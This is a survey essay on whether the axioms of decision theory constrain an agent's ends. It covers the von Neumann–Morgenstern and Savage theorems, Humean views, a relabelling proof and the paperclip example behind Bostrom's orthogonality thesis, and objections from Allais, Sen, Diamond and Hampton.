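# Whether the axioms of decision theory constrain an agent's ends

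## Preferences, axioms and what a representation theorem proves

Decision theory is the study of choice, especially by agents who are unsure what each option will lead to. Economists use it to model buyers and investors, while philosophers use it mostly to say what rationality requires. Most versions start from a few conditions on preferences, called axioms. One axiom rules out cycles, so someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk should not also prefer milk to tea. An agent is coherent by the standard of a given theory if its preferences satisfy that theory's axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls this "a minimal account of rationality", one that leaves aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

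A ban on cycles seems to have nothing to do with what the drinks are. This suggests that an agent could be coherent whatever its ends, which are the things it wants for their own sake, such as the welfare of its family or making as many paperclips as possible. Philosophers disagree about whether this is true, and the answer depends on exactly what the axioms are and what follows from them.

The earliest decision theory built in a particular end, money. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces the subject to Blaise Pascal's letters to Pierre Fermat in 1654. Pascal valued a gamble at its expected winnings, the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability. An even chance of $50 or $150 is then worth exactly $100. But this rule gives infinite value to the St Petersburg gamble, which pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8, and so on forever, because each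 possible prize adds fifty cents to the expected winnings. Yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed replacing money with the logarithm of a person's total wealth, which rises more and more slowly as wealth grows. That gave the gamble a finite value, but Bernoulli still gave everyone the same function to maximize. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive the function from the agent's own preferences, which appeared to free the theory from any particular end.

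### Preferences over lotteries

A ≽ B means that the agent weakly prefers A to B, that is, considers A at least as desirable as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B but not B ≽ A. The agent is indifferent between A and B, written A ∼ B, when A ≽ B and B ≽ A.

An outcome is whatever a choice may lead to, described as finely as the theory requires. It can be as simple as a holiday in Cardiff or, as in *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, an entire course of events. A lottery assigns a probability to each of a set of outcomes, and a sure outcome is a lottery that gives one outcome probability 1. A compound lottery has other lotteries as prizes. The mixture pA + (1−p)B yields A with probability p and B with probability 1−p, where A and B can be outcomes or lotteries. The theory assumes that an agent treats a compound lottery as equivalent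 to the simple lottery that gives the same final outcomes with the same probabilities. For example, a half chance of getting a ticket that has a half chance of winning the Cardiff holiday is equivalent to a quarter chance of the holiday. This assumption rules out preferring the compound lottery because two draws are more suspenseful than one.

### The four axioms

Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries: for all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Someone who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok satisfies it for that pair, and so does someone who thinks them equally good, but someone with no view does not. Having no view differs from indifference. Adding a free breakfast in Cardiff would make an indifferent traveller prefer Cardiff, but a traveller with no view may still have none. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires completeness, for example that a rational person must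 be able to say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to live to sixty. Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that one could fill the gaps in the agent's preferences without violating the other axioms.

Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. For example, if Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok, and Bangkok is at least as good as Amsterdam, then Cardiff is at least as good as Amsterdam. Critics such as Larry Temkin have argued that this can fail when different features matter in different comparisons. A buyer might compare one pair of cars on speed, the next on safety and the last on looks, and end up with preferences that form a cycle. The best-known defence of transitivity is that a trader could take money from such a buyer through a series of swaps.

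Continuity, which concerns trade-offs under risk, requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, then B ∼ pA + (1−p)C for some probability p between 0 and 1. If someone ranks Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last, some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam must be exactly as good for them as a sure trip to Bangkok. The axiom seems less plausible when A is ten dollars, B is the status quo and C is death, because many people feel that no chance of dying, however small, is worth ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

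Independence is the condition that whatever two lotteries share makes no difference to how they compare. For any C and any p with 0 < p ≤ 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. If you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, you should also prefer "heads Cardiff, tails stay at home" to "heads Bangkok, tails stay at home", because you stay at home either way if the coin lands tails, and you face the original comparison if it lands heads. People probably break this axiom more often than the other three, as an example below illustrates.

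### The theorem

A representation theorem is a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's version concerns lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that for all lotteries L and M:

L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M), where EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ).

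Here O₁ to Oₙ are the possible outcomes of the lottery L, and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. The number u(O) is the utility of outcome O, and EU(L) is the expected utility of L.

To sketch the proof, we assign utility 1 to the agent's best outcome and 0 to its worst. (If the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, we give them all the same number.) Continuity implies that every other outcome is as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and we set the outcome's utility to the chance of the best in that gamble. Independence implies that the agent is indifferent between any lottery and the compound lottery we get by replacing each prize with its matching gamble. The compound lottery has only the best and worst outcomes as final prizes, and its overall chance of the best equals the original lottery's expected utility. Independence also implies that a bigger chance of the best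 is better, so the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

An agent's utilities can be worked out from her preferences between gambles. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1. We then offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with some chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, and vary the chance until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4, since 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. If she were indifferent at 1/10 instead, its utility would be 1/10, and she would evidently think Bangkok hardly better than Amsterdam.

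Once the traveller's utilities are fixed, other preferences follow. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.375, while a 40 per cent chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, has 0.4. If she does not prefer the second gamble, her preferences violate at least one of the axioms.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4, which is again three quarters of the way up, and every comparison between lotteries stays the same. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in their zero and in the size of a degree, but the larger of two temperature gaps is the same on both scales. So the theorem gives no meaning to the claim that an outcome has twice the utility of another, or that it has zero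 utility in an absolute sense. It also doesn't justify comparisons between people. Two travellers with identical preferences over all these lotteries get identical numbers, even if one longs to go to Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

### What utility measures

The word "utility" causes much confusion here because it had an older meaning. Broome (1991), in *Utility*, quotes Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, for whom an object's utility was its tendency to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness". In the theorem, utility is a number that represents what the agent prefers, not how much good or happiness an object produces. A mother who would rather be miserable herself than have her son be miserable assigns higher utility to the outcome in which she suffers, even though she does not enjoy it.

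Even when someone cares only about her own good, her utility can rise with her good without being proportional to it. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, imagines measuring the goodness of a day by the hours a person spends thinking through deep problems in philosophy. She may well think one hour for certain is better than an even gamble between two hours and none. Expected utility theory allows this. If zero hours have utility 0, one hour 0.7 and two hours 1, the gamble has expected utility 0.5, so she takes the sure hour.

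Kenneth Arrow made a related point in 1951, in a passage that Broome quotes. If we square all the utilities, so that Bangkok's 0.75 becomes 0.5625, we can describe the same traveller as maximizing the expected square root of the new numbers. The original scale is more convenient because it makes the rule a plain average, but that is no evidence that it measures how well off she is. Some economists drew the opposite conclusion. John Harsanyi held that these utilities express how important various goals are to a person, and so belong in ethics. Broome thinks that Harsanyi's stated argument misunderstands the word "utility", but grants that he had a better argument available.

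Philosophers also dispute whether utility is anything real. On the view Buchak calls formalism, utility only summarizes preferences, and "maximize expected utility" can mean no more than "obey the axioms". On the view she calls psychological realism, utility corresponds to something in the agent's mind, such as strength of desire. A realist can then ask whether the agent's desires are as strong as they should be, for instance whether they track what is actually good. For a formalist, that question is about preferences, if it makes sense at all.

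### Savage's version

The probabilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries are given, but a cook wondering whether an egg is rotten has no given probability to use. Leonard Savage, a statistician, covered such cases in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His theory distinguishes states of the world, which the agent is uncertain about, from consequences, which are the outcomes she cares about. Acts are functions from states to consequences. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth. One act is to break it into the bowl, which gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and no omelette if it is rotten. Another is to throw it away, which gives a five-egg omelette in both states. Savage set out axioms on preferences between acts and proved that anyone who satisfies them acts as if she had a utility function over consequences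 and a single probability function over states, and preferred acts with higher expected utility. The probabilities are derived from her preferences. If the cook would rather bet on the egg being good than on a coin landing heads, for the same prize, she counts a good egg as more likely than heads.

### Describing choices and judging them

A representation theorem is a mathematical result showing that preferences of one form also have another form. It does not settle whether anyone has such preferences or whether anyone ought to, which are separate questions.

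Read as a description of how agents behave, the theory is a hypothesis that observation can refute. Maurice Allais produced the most famous counterevidence in the 1950s. Suppose one of a hundred numbered tickets will be drawn. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the remaining one. Many of the same people prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. No utility function fits both preferences. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, the first preference implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies that it is smaller. The two choices differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay. Within each choice, those tickets pay the same whichever option one picks, so independence requires that they not affect one's preference.

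This evidence does not refute the axioms if they are read as norms, because a rule can be correct even if people break it. Decision theorists still disagree about whether people who make the Allais choices are irrational or whether rationality does not require independence.

The two readings go with different ideas of preference. Economists in the "revealed preference" tradition identify an agent's preferences with what it chooses or would choose. Completeness is then trivially true, since an agent who faces two options will end up with one of them. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one thing is more desirable than another. Such a judgement explains the agent's choice, and an agent need not have one for every pair of options. Philosophers also put the theory to a third use, which Buchak calls interpretive. Frank Ramsey, for example, assumed in 1926 that people's preferences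 fit the axioms and used that assumption to work out how strongly they believe and desire things.

Buchak also distinguishes two norms that are easy to confuse. The first is that you should maximize the expectation of the utility function you have. The second is that there should be some utility function whose expectation you maximize. Only the second is equivalent to obeying the axioms. It constrains your ends very little, since any utility function will do, and you could satisfy it by changing what you want.

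### Structural and substantive rationality

Philosophers draw a more general distinction between structural rationality, which is having attitudes that fit together, and substantive rationality, which is having attitudes that respond to the reasons there are, including reasons to want one thing more than another. Someone who prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok, Bangkok to Cardiff and Cardiff to Amsterdam fails structurally, though there is nothing wrong with wanting to visit any of the three. Fogal's example of a substantive failure is a person who spends his life memorizing telephone numbers. His beliefs may be consistent, his preferences transitive and his study methods excellent. If he is irrational, it is because there is so little reason to want such a life.

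According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), one can often spot a structural failure without knowing anything about the agent's circumstances and, to some extent, without looking at what the attitudes are about. Believing something and also believing its opposite is incoherent whatever the subject. But judging whether it is sensible for someone to apply to medical school requires knowing her prospects, the costs and whether she would like being a doctor. Buchak compares the axioms of decision theory to the laws of logic in this respect. Logic can show that a set of beliefs is inconsistent, but not which of them the evidence supports.

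The distinction has critics. Some philosophers would reserve the word "rationality" for coherence and say that the man with the telephone numbers merely fails to respond to his reasons. Others try to reduce one kind of rationality to the other, or deny that the distinction is sound. Fogal and Worsnip's *Which Reasons?* argues that the difference is deep.

If the axioms belong wholly to structural rationality, they are neutral about content, in that they restrict how an agent's preferences are arranged but not what those preferences are about. An agent that cared only about paperclips could then satisfy all of them, and any objection to its ends would have to come from outside decision theory. But this neutrality is a philosophical claim that the theorem does not establish. The axioms might rule out wanting some things for their own sake, or they might not constrain preferences at all until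 someone has judged which differences between outcomes are worth caring about. Even if the axioms are neutral, some coherent ends might still be irrational, and there might be limits on which ends we can intelligibly attribute to an agent.

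## The case that coherence leaves ends open

### Hume and the moderate Humeans

David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) contains the best-known statement that reason does not determine our ends. Hume wrote that someone could "prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger without going against reason. He thought the same of someone who chose their own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness, or who preferred a lesser good to one they admitted was greater.

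Hume's argument starts from what reasoning can do, which is to discover relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and between causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he must pay, and if he wanted nothing, the total would not move him to do anything. Hume inferred that reasoning alone can neither produce a desire nor oppose one. He also argued that a belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, whereas a passion such as anger, like thirst, represents nothing and so cannot conflict with the truth.

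Hume allowed that people call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief or when someone chooses means that will not achieve the end. A person who wants a fruit because she expects it to taste excellent will lose the desire when she learns that it doesn't. In both cases, Hume said, the mistake is in the judgement, not the desire.

Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes two positions that follow Hume. An extreme Humean holds that no preference is irrational. A moderate Humean agrees about individual preferences but thinks that some combinations of them are irrational, such as a cycle. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, defines the moderate view as holding that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable, including a self-destructive one. Mamou defends this view against Broome, who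 argues that it reduces to the extreme one.

Hume may not have been a moderate Humean. Sugden (2006) argues in *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory* that Hume denied that actions can be rational at all, and saw desires as psychological forces to which standards of consistency do not apply. Hume's argument also seems to prove more than a moderate can accept. If one desire cannot conflict with the truth, it is hard to see how three desires that form a cycle could. The moderate needs some further reason to condemn the cycle.

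The view does not assume that people are selfish. Morris and Ripstein, in *Practical Rationality and Preference*, a collection of essays for the philosopher David Gauthier, note that the interests in the theory are always the agent's own but need not be about the agent. Someone who wants to set up just institutions has ends in the same sense as someone who wants to be rich.

### Why take an agent's own ends as the standard?

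In *What's Special About Humeanism*, Hubin (1999) splits the modern Humean view into two claims. The first is that anyone who has a reason to pursue an end also has a reason to take the means to it. Hubin thinks almost everyone should accept this, and reads Kant as accepting it. The second, more controversial claim is that an agent's reasons ultimately come from its own desires, values or concerns, whatever these happen to be.

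Many people find the second claim attractive because reasons ought to be able to motivate, and desires do motivate. Christine Korsgaard objected that this gives Humeans no advantage, since defenders of any theory can say that a rational person would be moved by whatever the theory counts as reasons. Hubin replies that criticism based on a person's own aims is "unshruggable". A woman who is told that her plan will lower the total happiness in the world can answer that she doesn't care about total happiness, but she can't answer that way if she is shown that the plan will defeat her own aims. Hubin doubts that such criticism would keep its force if concern for others were built into the definition of rationality, because an immoralist could then ask why anyone should care about being rational.

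This explains why criticism based on a person's own ends is especially likely to move them. But an argument can be correct even if it fails to move the person it addresses, so the woman's indifference to total happiness does not prove that she has no reason to promote it. Hubin presents his argument as a reply to one attack on the Humean view, not as a full defence.

Another worry is that a theory that accepts any end demands nothing of anyone. *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (Hubin 2001) compares such a theory to the king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who is always obeyed because he orders only what will happen anyway.

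Hubin thinks the complaint is fair if preferences are nothing more than choices. He imagines Arnold, who pays a dollar to sit in a Jacuzzi, another to move to the sauna, another for the swimming pool and a fourth to return to the Jacuzzi. Arnold behaves like a person with cyclical preferences who keeps paying to swap one thing for another, yet he is only enjoying a spa, and nobody would call him irrational. If preferences were nothing more than choices, some set of preferences would make sense of anything a person did, and no one could be incoherent. Hubin concludes that preferences must be something other than actual behaviour. People can then fail to pursue what they want, and they can be irrational even on a theory that takes their ends as given.

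### The relabelling proof

Hume's argument depends on a theory of what desires are, but a more exact argument for neutrality requires only the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

Take an agent whose preferences ≽ over lotteries satisfy the four axioms, and let σ be any one-to-one swap of the outcomes. Each outcome O gives way to an outcome σ(O), and no two outcomes give way to the same one. We apply σ to a lottery by changing the prizes and keeping the probabilities. If a lottery offers Cardiff with probability 3/4 and Amsterdam with probability 1/4, the new lottery offers σ(Cardiff) with probability 3/4 and σ(Amsterdam) with probability 1/4. Mixtures therefore survive the swap:

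σ(pA + (1−p)B) = pσ(A) + (1−p)σ(B).

Now define the preferences ≽′ of a second agent by the rule

σ(A) ≽′ σ(B) if and only if A ≽ B.

Every lottery is σ(A) for exactly one lottery A, so the rule covers every comparison. The second agent satisfies all four axioms:

- Completeness: the first agent has A ≽ B or B ≽ A, so the second has σ(A) ≽′ σ(B) or σ(B) ≽′ σ(A).
- Transitivity: if σ(A) ≽′ σ(B) and σ(B) ≽′ σ(C), then A ≽ B and B ≽ C. Hence A ≽ C, and so σ(A) ≽′ σ(C).
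- Continuity: if σ(A) ≽′ σ(B) ≽′ σ(C), then A ≽ B ≽ C, so B ∼ pA + (1−p)C for some p. Hence σ(B) ∼′ pσ(A) + (1−p)σ(C).
- Independence: σ(A) ≽′ σ(B) holds exactly when A ≽ B, which holds exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. That in turn holds exactly when pσ(A) + (1−p)σ(C) ≽′ pσ(B) + (1−p)σ(C).

The proof works because the axioms involve only preference and mixture, and the swap preserves both. Take any coherent agent whose favourite outcome is Y, and swap Y with any other outcome X in its preferences. The result is a coherent agent whose favourite is X. So the axioms allow an agent to want any outcome above all others.

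The representation theorem gives a stronger result than a swap, which only rearranges an existing pattern of utilities. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states the theorem as an "if and only if", so you can assign any numbers to the outcomes, rank lotteries by their expected value, and the ranking will satisfy the axioms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a similar point about rankings. If an agent can rank a countable set of outcomes without gaps or cycles, some utility function fits the ranking, and taking expected values extends it to lotteries in a way that satisfies continuity and independence.

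None of this depends on what the outcomes are. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), for example, applies the same theorem to preferences over whole sequences of events. The mathematics is also undisputed, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof of the theorem.

### Paperclips and lives

Suppose an agent wants only to maximize the number of paperclips made. Each outcome consists of a number of paperclips made and a number of lives saved, both between 0 and 100, and the agent's utility is the number of paperclips. It prefers one paperclip and no lives saved to no paperclips and a hundred lives saved. It also prefers an even chance of 100 paperclips or none to 40 paperclips for certain, because the gamble's expected utility is 50. These preferences are appalling, but they satisfy the axioms because they rank options by expected utility.

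If we swap the two numbers in every outcome, "70 paperclips and 20 lives" becomes "20 paperclips and 70 lives", and we get a new agent whose utility is the number of lives saved. It would rather save one life than make a hundred paperclips, and it prefers an even chance of saving 100 people or none to saving 40 for certain.

Each preference of the paperclip agent matches a preference of the lifesaving agent, so if one agent's preferences contained a cycle, the other's would too. Someone who condemns the first agent's ends and admires the second's must therefore appeal to something that the axioms leave out, such as the value of a life.

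### The orthogonality thesis

The paperclip agent is a stock example in writing about the risks of AI. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces it to a 2003 work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom used it to illustrate his orthogonality thesis, that in principle more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. His other examples were an AI whose only basic goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that calculates digits of pi forever. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictured a graph that has intelligence on one axis, goals on the other, and a possible agent at nearly every point.

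Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He argued that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The relabelling proof supports part of the orthogonality thesis. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) observes that classical decision theory keeps what an agent knows separate from what it values, and the proof shows that exchanging the values creates no incoherence. But coherence doesn't imply intelligence, since an agent could have perfectly coherent preferences about paperclips and be hopeless at making them. Conversely, Bostrom notes that even a superintelligent agent might lack full instrumental rationality in some domains. Getting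 from the proof to the thesis requires the further premise that the ability to plan carries over from one end to another. This is plausible for a general planner, though some ends are harder to pursue than others. Saving lives, for example, takes medical knowledge that a paperclip maker might never need.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues for a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. His examples include AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run, but he argues that physically possible agents could have such goals too. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* states the thesis more cautiously still: training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or what is morally good, or have any other particular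 goal. One could accept this while doubting that every combination of intelligence and goals is possible.

The thesis fits well with Hume's theory of motivation but does not require it. If beliefs alone never motivate, an agent cannot acquire new ends just by learning more. Bostrom argues that even if some beliefs do motivate, such as beliefs about what is morally right, a strong enough standing desire might override them, or a highly intelligent agent might never form them.

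Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in any richer sense. Derek Parfit thought it irrational to be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no position on whether Parfit was right, because a person with that indifference could still plan very well. So the orthogonality thesis could be true even if the moderate Humean view is false and some coherent ends are irrational.

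### What the proof leaves undecided

The proof concerns only the axioms, and there may be other requirements of reason. Two sets of preferences can be equally coherent even if there is much more reason to have one than the other, just as the evidence may favour one of two consistent stories. Stephen Darwall, whose view Hubin reports, argued that formal theories of choice do not depend on the Humean view. These theories connect the ranking of sure outcomes with choices under risk, and they do so equally well whether or not the ranking comes from the agent's desires. A person who ranks outcomes by how good they really are can use expected utility theory as easily as one who ranks them by whim.

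The proof also doesn't show how likely such agents are. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic, on the grounds that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason not to expect animals that care only about paperclips. It would count against the orthogonality thesis only if all minds that did not evolve had to be like evolved ones in this respect. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal such as counting sand than one with human-like values, but he stressed that a logically possible combination of goal and intelligence might still be hard to create.

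### Where a restriction on ends could still enter

The relabelling proof takes a set of outcomes as given, but someone has to decide what the set contains and which differences between outcomes count. Hubin imagines a man who longs for his estranged brother's respect but refuses a surgeon's offer to produce it by operating on the brother's brain, because he does not want it that way. Hubin treats earned respect and surgically produced respect as different outcomes because the man cares about the difference, so the agent's own concerns settle how finely to describe outcomes. Broome argues that if any description is allowed, the axioms no longer forbid anything, and that the remedy is to judge which differences are worth caring about. An agent may also have ends that a theory's outcomes cannot express. The proof only swaps outcomes with one another, so it does not show that an agent can care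 about the risks it takes, as opposed to their results.

The argument for obeying the axioms might also assume certain ends. The danger of losing money to a trader gives an agent a reason to avoid cyclic preferences if it minds being poorer, but perhaps not if it is indifferent to money or enjoys trading for its own sake.

Some philosophers think that rationality requires more than coherence. Korsgaard's *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) argues that we can be required to take the means to our ends only if other principles determine which ends we should adopt. If so, a theory of reason without such principles cannot support a requirement to pursue our ends efficiently either. Hubin thinks this kind of objection misunderstands the purpose of an instrumental theory, which was never meant to provide reasons for having ultimate ends. The question remains open. In *Rethinking the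 Moral Problem* (2024), Smith gives up his earlier account of how we can rationally criticize what people want for its own sake, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

Finally, the proof starts with an agent that already has preferences, and an agent may have to meet certain conditions to have any. Bostrom suggests that a goal may belong to an agent only if it is suitably connected to how the agent makes decisions. Hubin similarly describes valuing something as being in a state that typically moves one to act, and he holds that an agent can value any coherent state of affairs for its own sake. Other philosophers hold that we can attribute beliefs and desires to a creature only if those beliefs and desires portray it as mostly sensible. If they are right, it may be impossible for any creature to want only paperclips, even though such preferences would satisfy every axiom.

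## The objection that the axioms forbid some ends

The relabelling proof shows that the axioms allow an agent to rank any outcome above all others. But people also care about things that do not look like outcomes, such as how sure they were of a prize, whether they behaved politely, or whether everyone had a fair chance. Preferences that express these concerns seem to violate the axioms. Critics conclude that decision theory is not neutral about ends, because it rules out reasonable concerns.

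### Caring about certainty

Allais's original problem used larger sums than the version described earlier. As Mongin, in *The Allais paradox*, presents it, a person makes two choices, with prizes in millions of French francs:

- S₁ pays 100 for certain. R₁ pays 500 with probability 0.10, 100 with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01.
- S₂ pays 100 with probability 0.11 and otherwise nothing. R₂ pays 500 with probability 0.10 and otherwise nothing.

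Allais thought that a very prudent person would choose S₁ and R₂. As in the earlier version, no utility function fits both choices. Once we cancel what the two options in each choice have in common, the first choice requires 0.11u(100) to be greater than 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0), and the second requires it to be smaller. The fact that a second fortune matters less than the first therefore can't explain both choices.

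Allais had reasons for these choices. S₁ guarantees a fortune, so even a 1 per cent chance of getting nothing seems a lot to accept. In the second choice nothing is guaranteed, the chances of winning are almost equal, and one prize is five times the other. Mongin shows that Allais meant the problem as an argument about the "rational man", although economists later treated it mainly as evidence about how people behave. If Allais was right, the axioms rule out a reasonable concern with certainty.

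### Politeness and what a menu reveals

Two examples by the economist Amartya Sen involve no risk. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses both at length. In one, a guest thinks it rude to take the largest slice of cake. When she can choose between a small and a medium slice, she takes the small one, but when there is also a large slice, she takes the medium one.

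The guest's choices violate the contraction condition, which says that an option chosen from a menu should still be chosen if the menu shrinks and the option remains. Anyone who always picks the top option on one fixed ranking satisfies this condition, because the top option stays on top when others are removed. So no fixed ranking of the slices explains her choices. This failure is more basic than a cycle, because she has no ranking that could be transitive or intransitive.

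In Sen's other example, someone would rather have tea at an acquaintance's home than stay away, but she stays away if the acquaintance offers her a choice of tea or cocaine. She does so because of what she learns about the host from the offer, not because the cocaine tempts her.

### Fair chances

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that the axioms do not allow an agent to care whether chance distributes a good fairly. Mark Machina later illustrated the objection with a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children. She is indifferent between giving it to her daughter (D) and giving it to her son (S), but she would rather toss a coin than do either.

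Independence rules this out. Since D ∼ S, mixing each with an equal chance of S gives

½D + ½S ∼ ½S + ½S = S.

The coin toss must be exactly as good as handing the treat to her son. Its utility is the average of two equal numbers, so it cannot be higher than either.

### Absolute priority

Some people hold that one end takes absolute priority over another, so that no gain in the lesser end justifies any risk to the greater. An agent that puts lives before paperclips in this way always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number of lives saved, and considers the expected number of paperclips only to break ties.

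Let A be one life saved and one paperclip made, B one life saved and no paperclip, and C neither. The agent prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. If p is less than 1, the gamble puts the life at risk, so the agent prefers B. If p is 1, the gamble is the same as A, which the agent prefers to B. The agent is therefore not indifferent at any value of p, and its preferences violate continuity.

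The agent violates only continuity. It satisfies the other three axioms because it can compare any two lotteries, its preferences contain no cycles, and mixing both lotteries with a third never changes which has more expected lives or, in a tie, more expected paperclips. Thalos (2017), in *Expectational v. Instrumental Reasoning*, concludes more generally that under expected utility theory there is nothing a person can refuse to stake.

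### Hampton's objection

Jean Hampton argued that expected utility theory includes a view about what matters. Her paper *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason* (1994) contrasts two accounts of the theory. Gauthier took the theory to spell out the idea that reason only finds means to ends. Savage's work suggests that it describes the form of our reasoning and is not about means and ends.

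The examples pose a problem for Gauthier's account. A theory of means should take the mother's ends as they are, but she apparently has to stop caring about the coin toss to satisfy independence. *Expected Utility Theory and Consequentialism* (2009), a chapter of Hampton's posthumous book, examines a more careful defence, which says that the theory shows how to satisfy a preference when one has many others. But a rule for combining ends is not neutral if it excludes some of them.

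### Putting the concern into the outcome

The standard defence is that the critics describe outcomes too coarsely. For a mother who cares about fairness, "my daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" and "my daughter gets the treat because I chose her" are different outcomes. Suppose she gives utility 1 to either child getting the treat by a toss and 0 to either child getting it by her choice. The toss then has expected utility ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, and a direct gift has 0. Her preference for the toss no longer violates independence, because the toss is no longer a mixture of the two direct gifts.

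Regret can do the same job for Allais's choices. Baccelli and Mongin set out this defence with an urn of 100 numbered balls:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| R₁ | 500 | 0 with regret | 100 |
| S₂ | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| R₂ | 500 | 0 without regret | 0 |

Drawing ball 11 hurts more after picking R₁, which meant giving up a certain fortune, than after picking R₂, when the agent was likely to get nothing anyway. Suppose the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 are 0, 1 and 2, and the utility of 0 with regret is −10. R₁ is then worth 0.10 × 2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.99, slightly less than S₁, which is worth 1. R₂ is worth 0.20 and S₂ only 0.11. An agent with these utilities makes Allais's choices and maximizes expected utility.

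### Baccelli and Mongin's three charges

Many writers worry that this defence is too easy. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that under it "no longer is zero the same as zero". Philosophers usually respond by proposing limits on which differences between outcomes may count. Baccelli and Mongin think the defence has three other faults that these limits don't address.

One is that the table is incomplete. It records regret in a single box, but someone who picks S₁ and draws one of balls 1–10 might also regret missing 500 million. Once we include every regret, the result depends on how they weigh against each other.

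Another is logical triviality. The relevant axiom for the table is Savage's sure-thing principle, a relative of independence. If two acts have the same consequence in some states, replacing that shared consequence with another should not change which act one prefers. If the consequences are described without the regret, changing the prize on balls 12–100 from 100 to 0 turns the first choice into the second, so the principle requires the same preference in both. Adding the regret makes the choices differ on ball 11 too, so the principle no longer applies. It then permits Allais's choices but doesn't explain them. Baccelli and Mongin want a description on which the principle, together with the first choice, implies the second.

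Their last objection is that the redescriptions are isolated from the rest of decision theory, which already has detailed theories of regret, disappointment and the influence of menus. They propose using such a theory to develop each redescription, then checking whether the redescription can both preserve the axiom and yield the puzzling choices.

Baccelli and Mongin find that replies to Sen's examples partly succeed. Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura devised a theory in which a norm forbids some options on each menu. Politeness forbids the medium slice when the only alternative is the small one, so a contraction condition limited to permitted options does not apply to the guest's choice. For the tea case, Bossert treats "go and have tea" as an option with two possible outcomes, tea in a house with cocaine and tea in a house without it. A single ranking then explains both choices, but the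 smaller menu is no longer part of the larger one. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that the contraction condition survives only trivially.

That seems too harsh in the cake example. They mention another description, on which the guest chooses first between the second-largest slice and the largest, and then among the smallest, the second-largest and the largest. She takes the second-largest both times. Since the first menu is part of the second, this is what the contraction condition requires.

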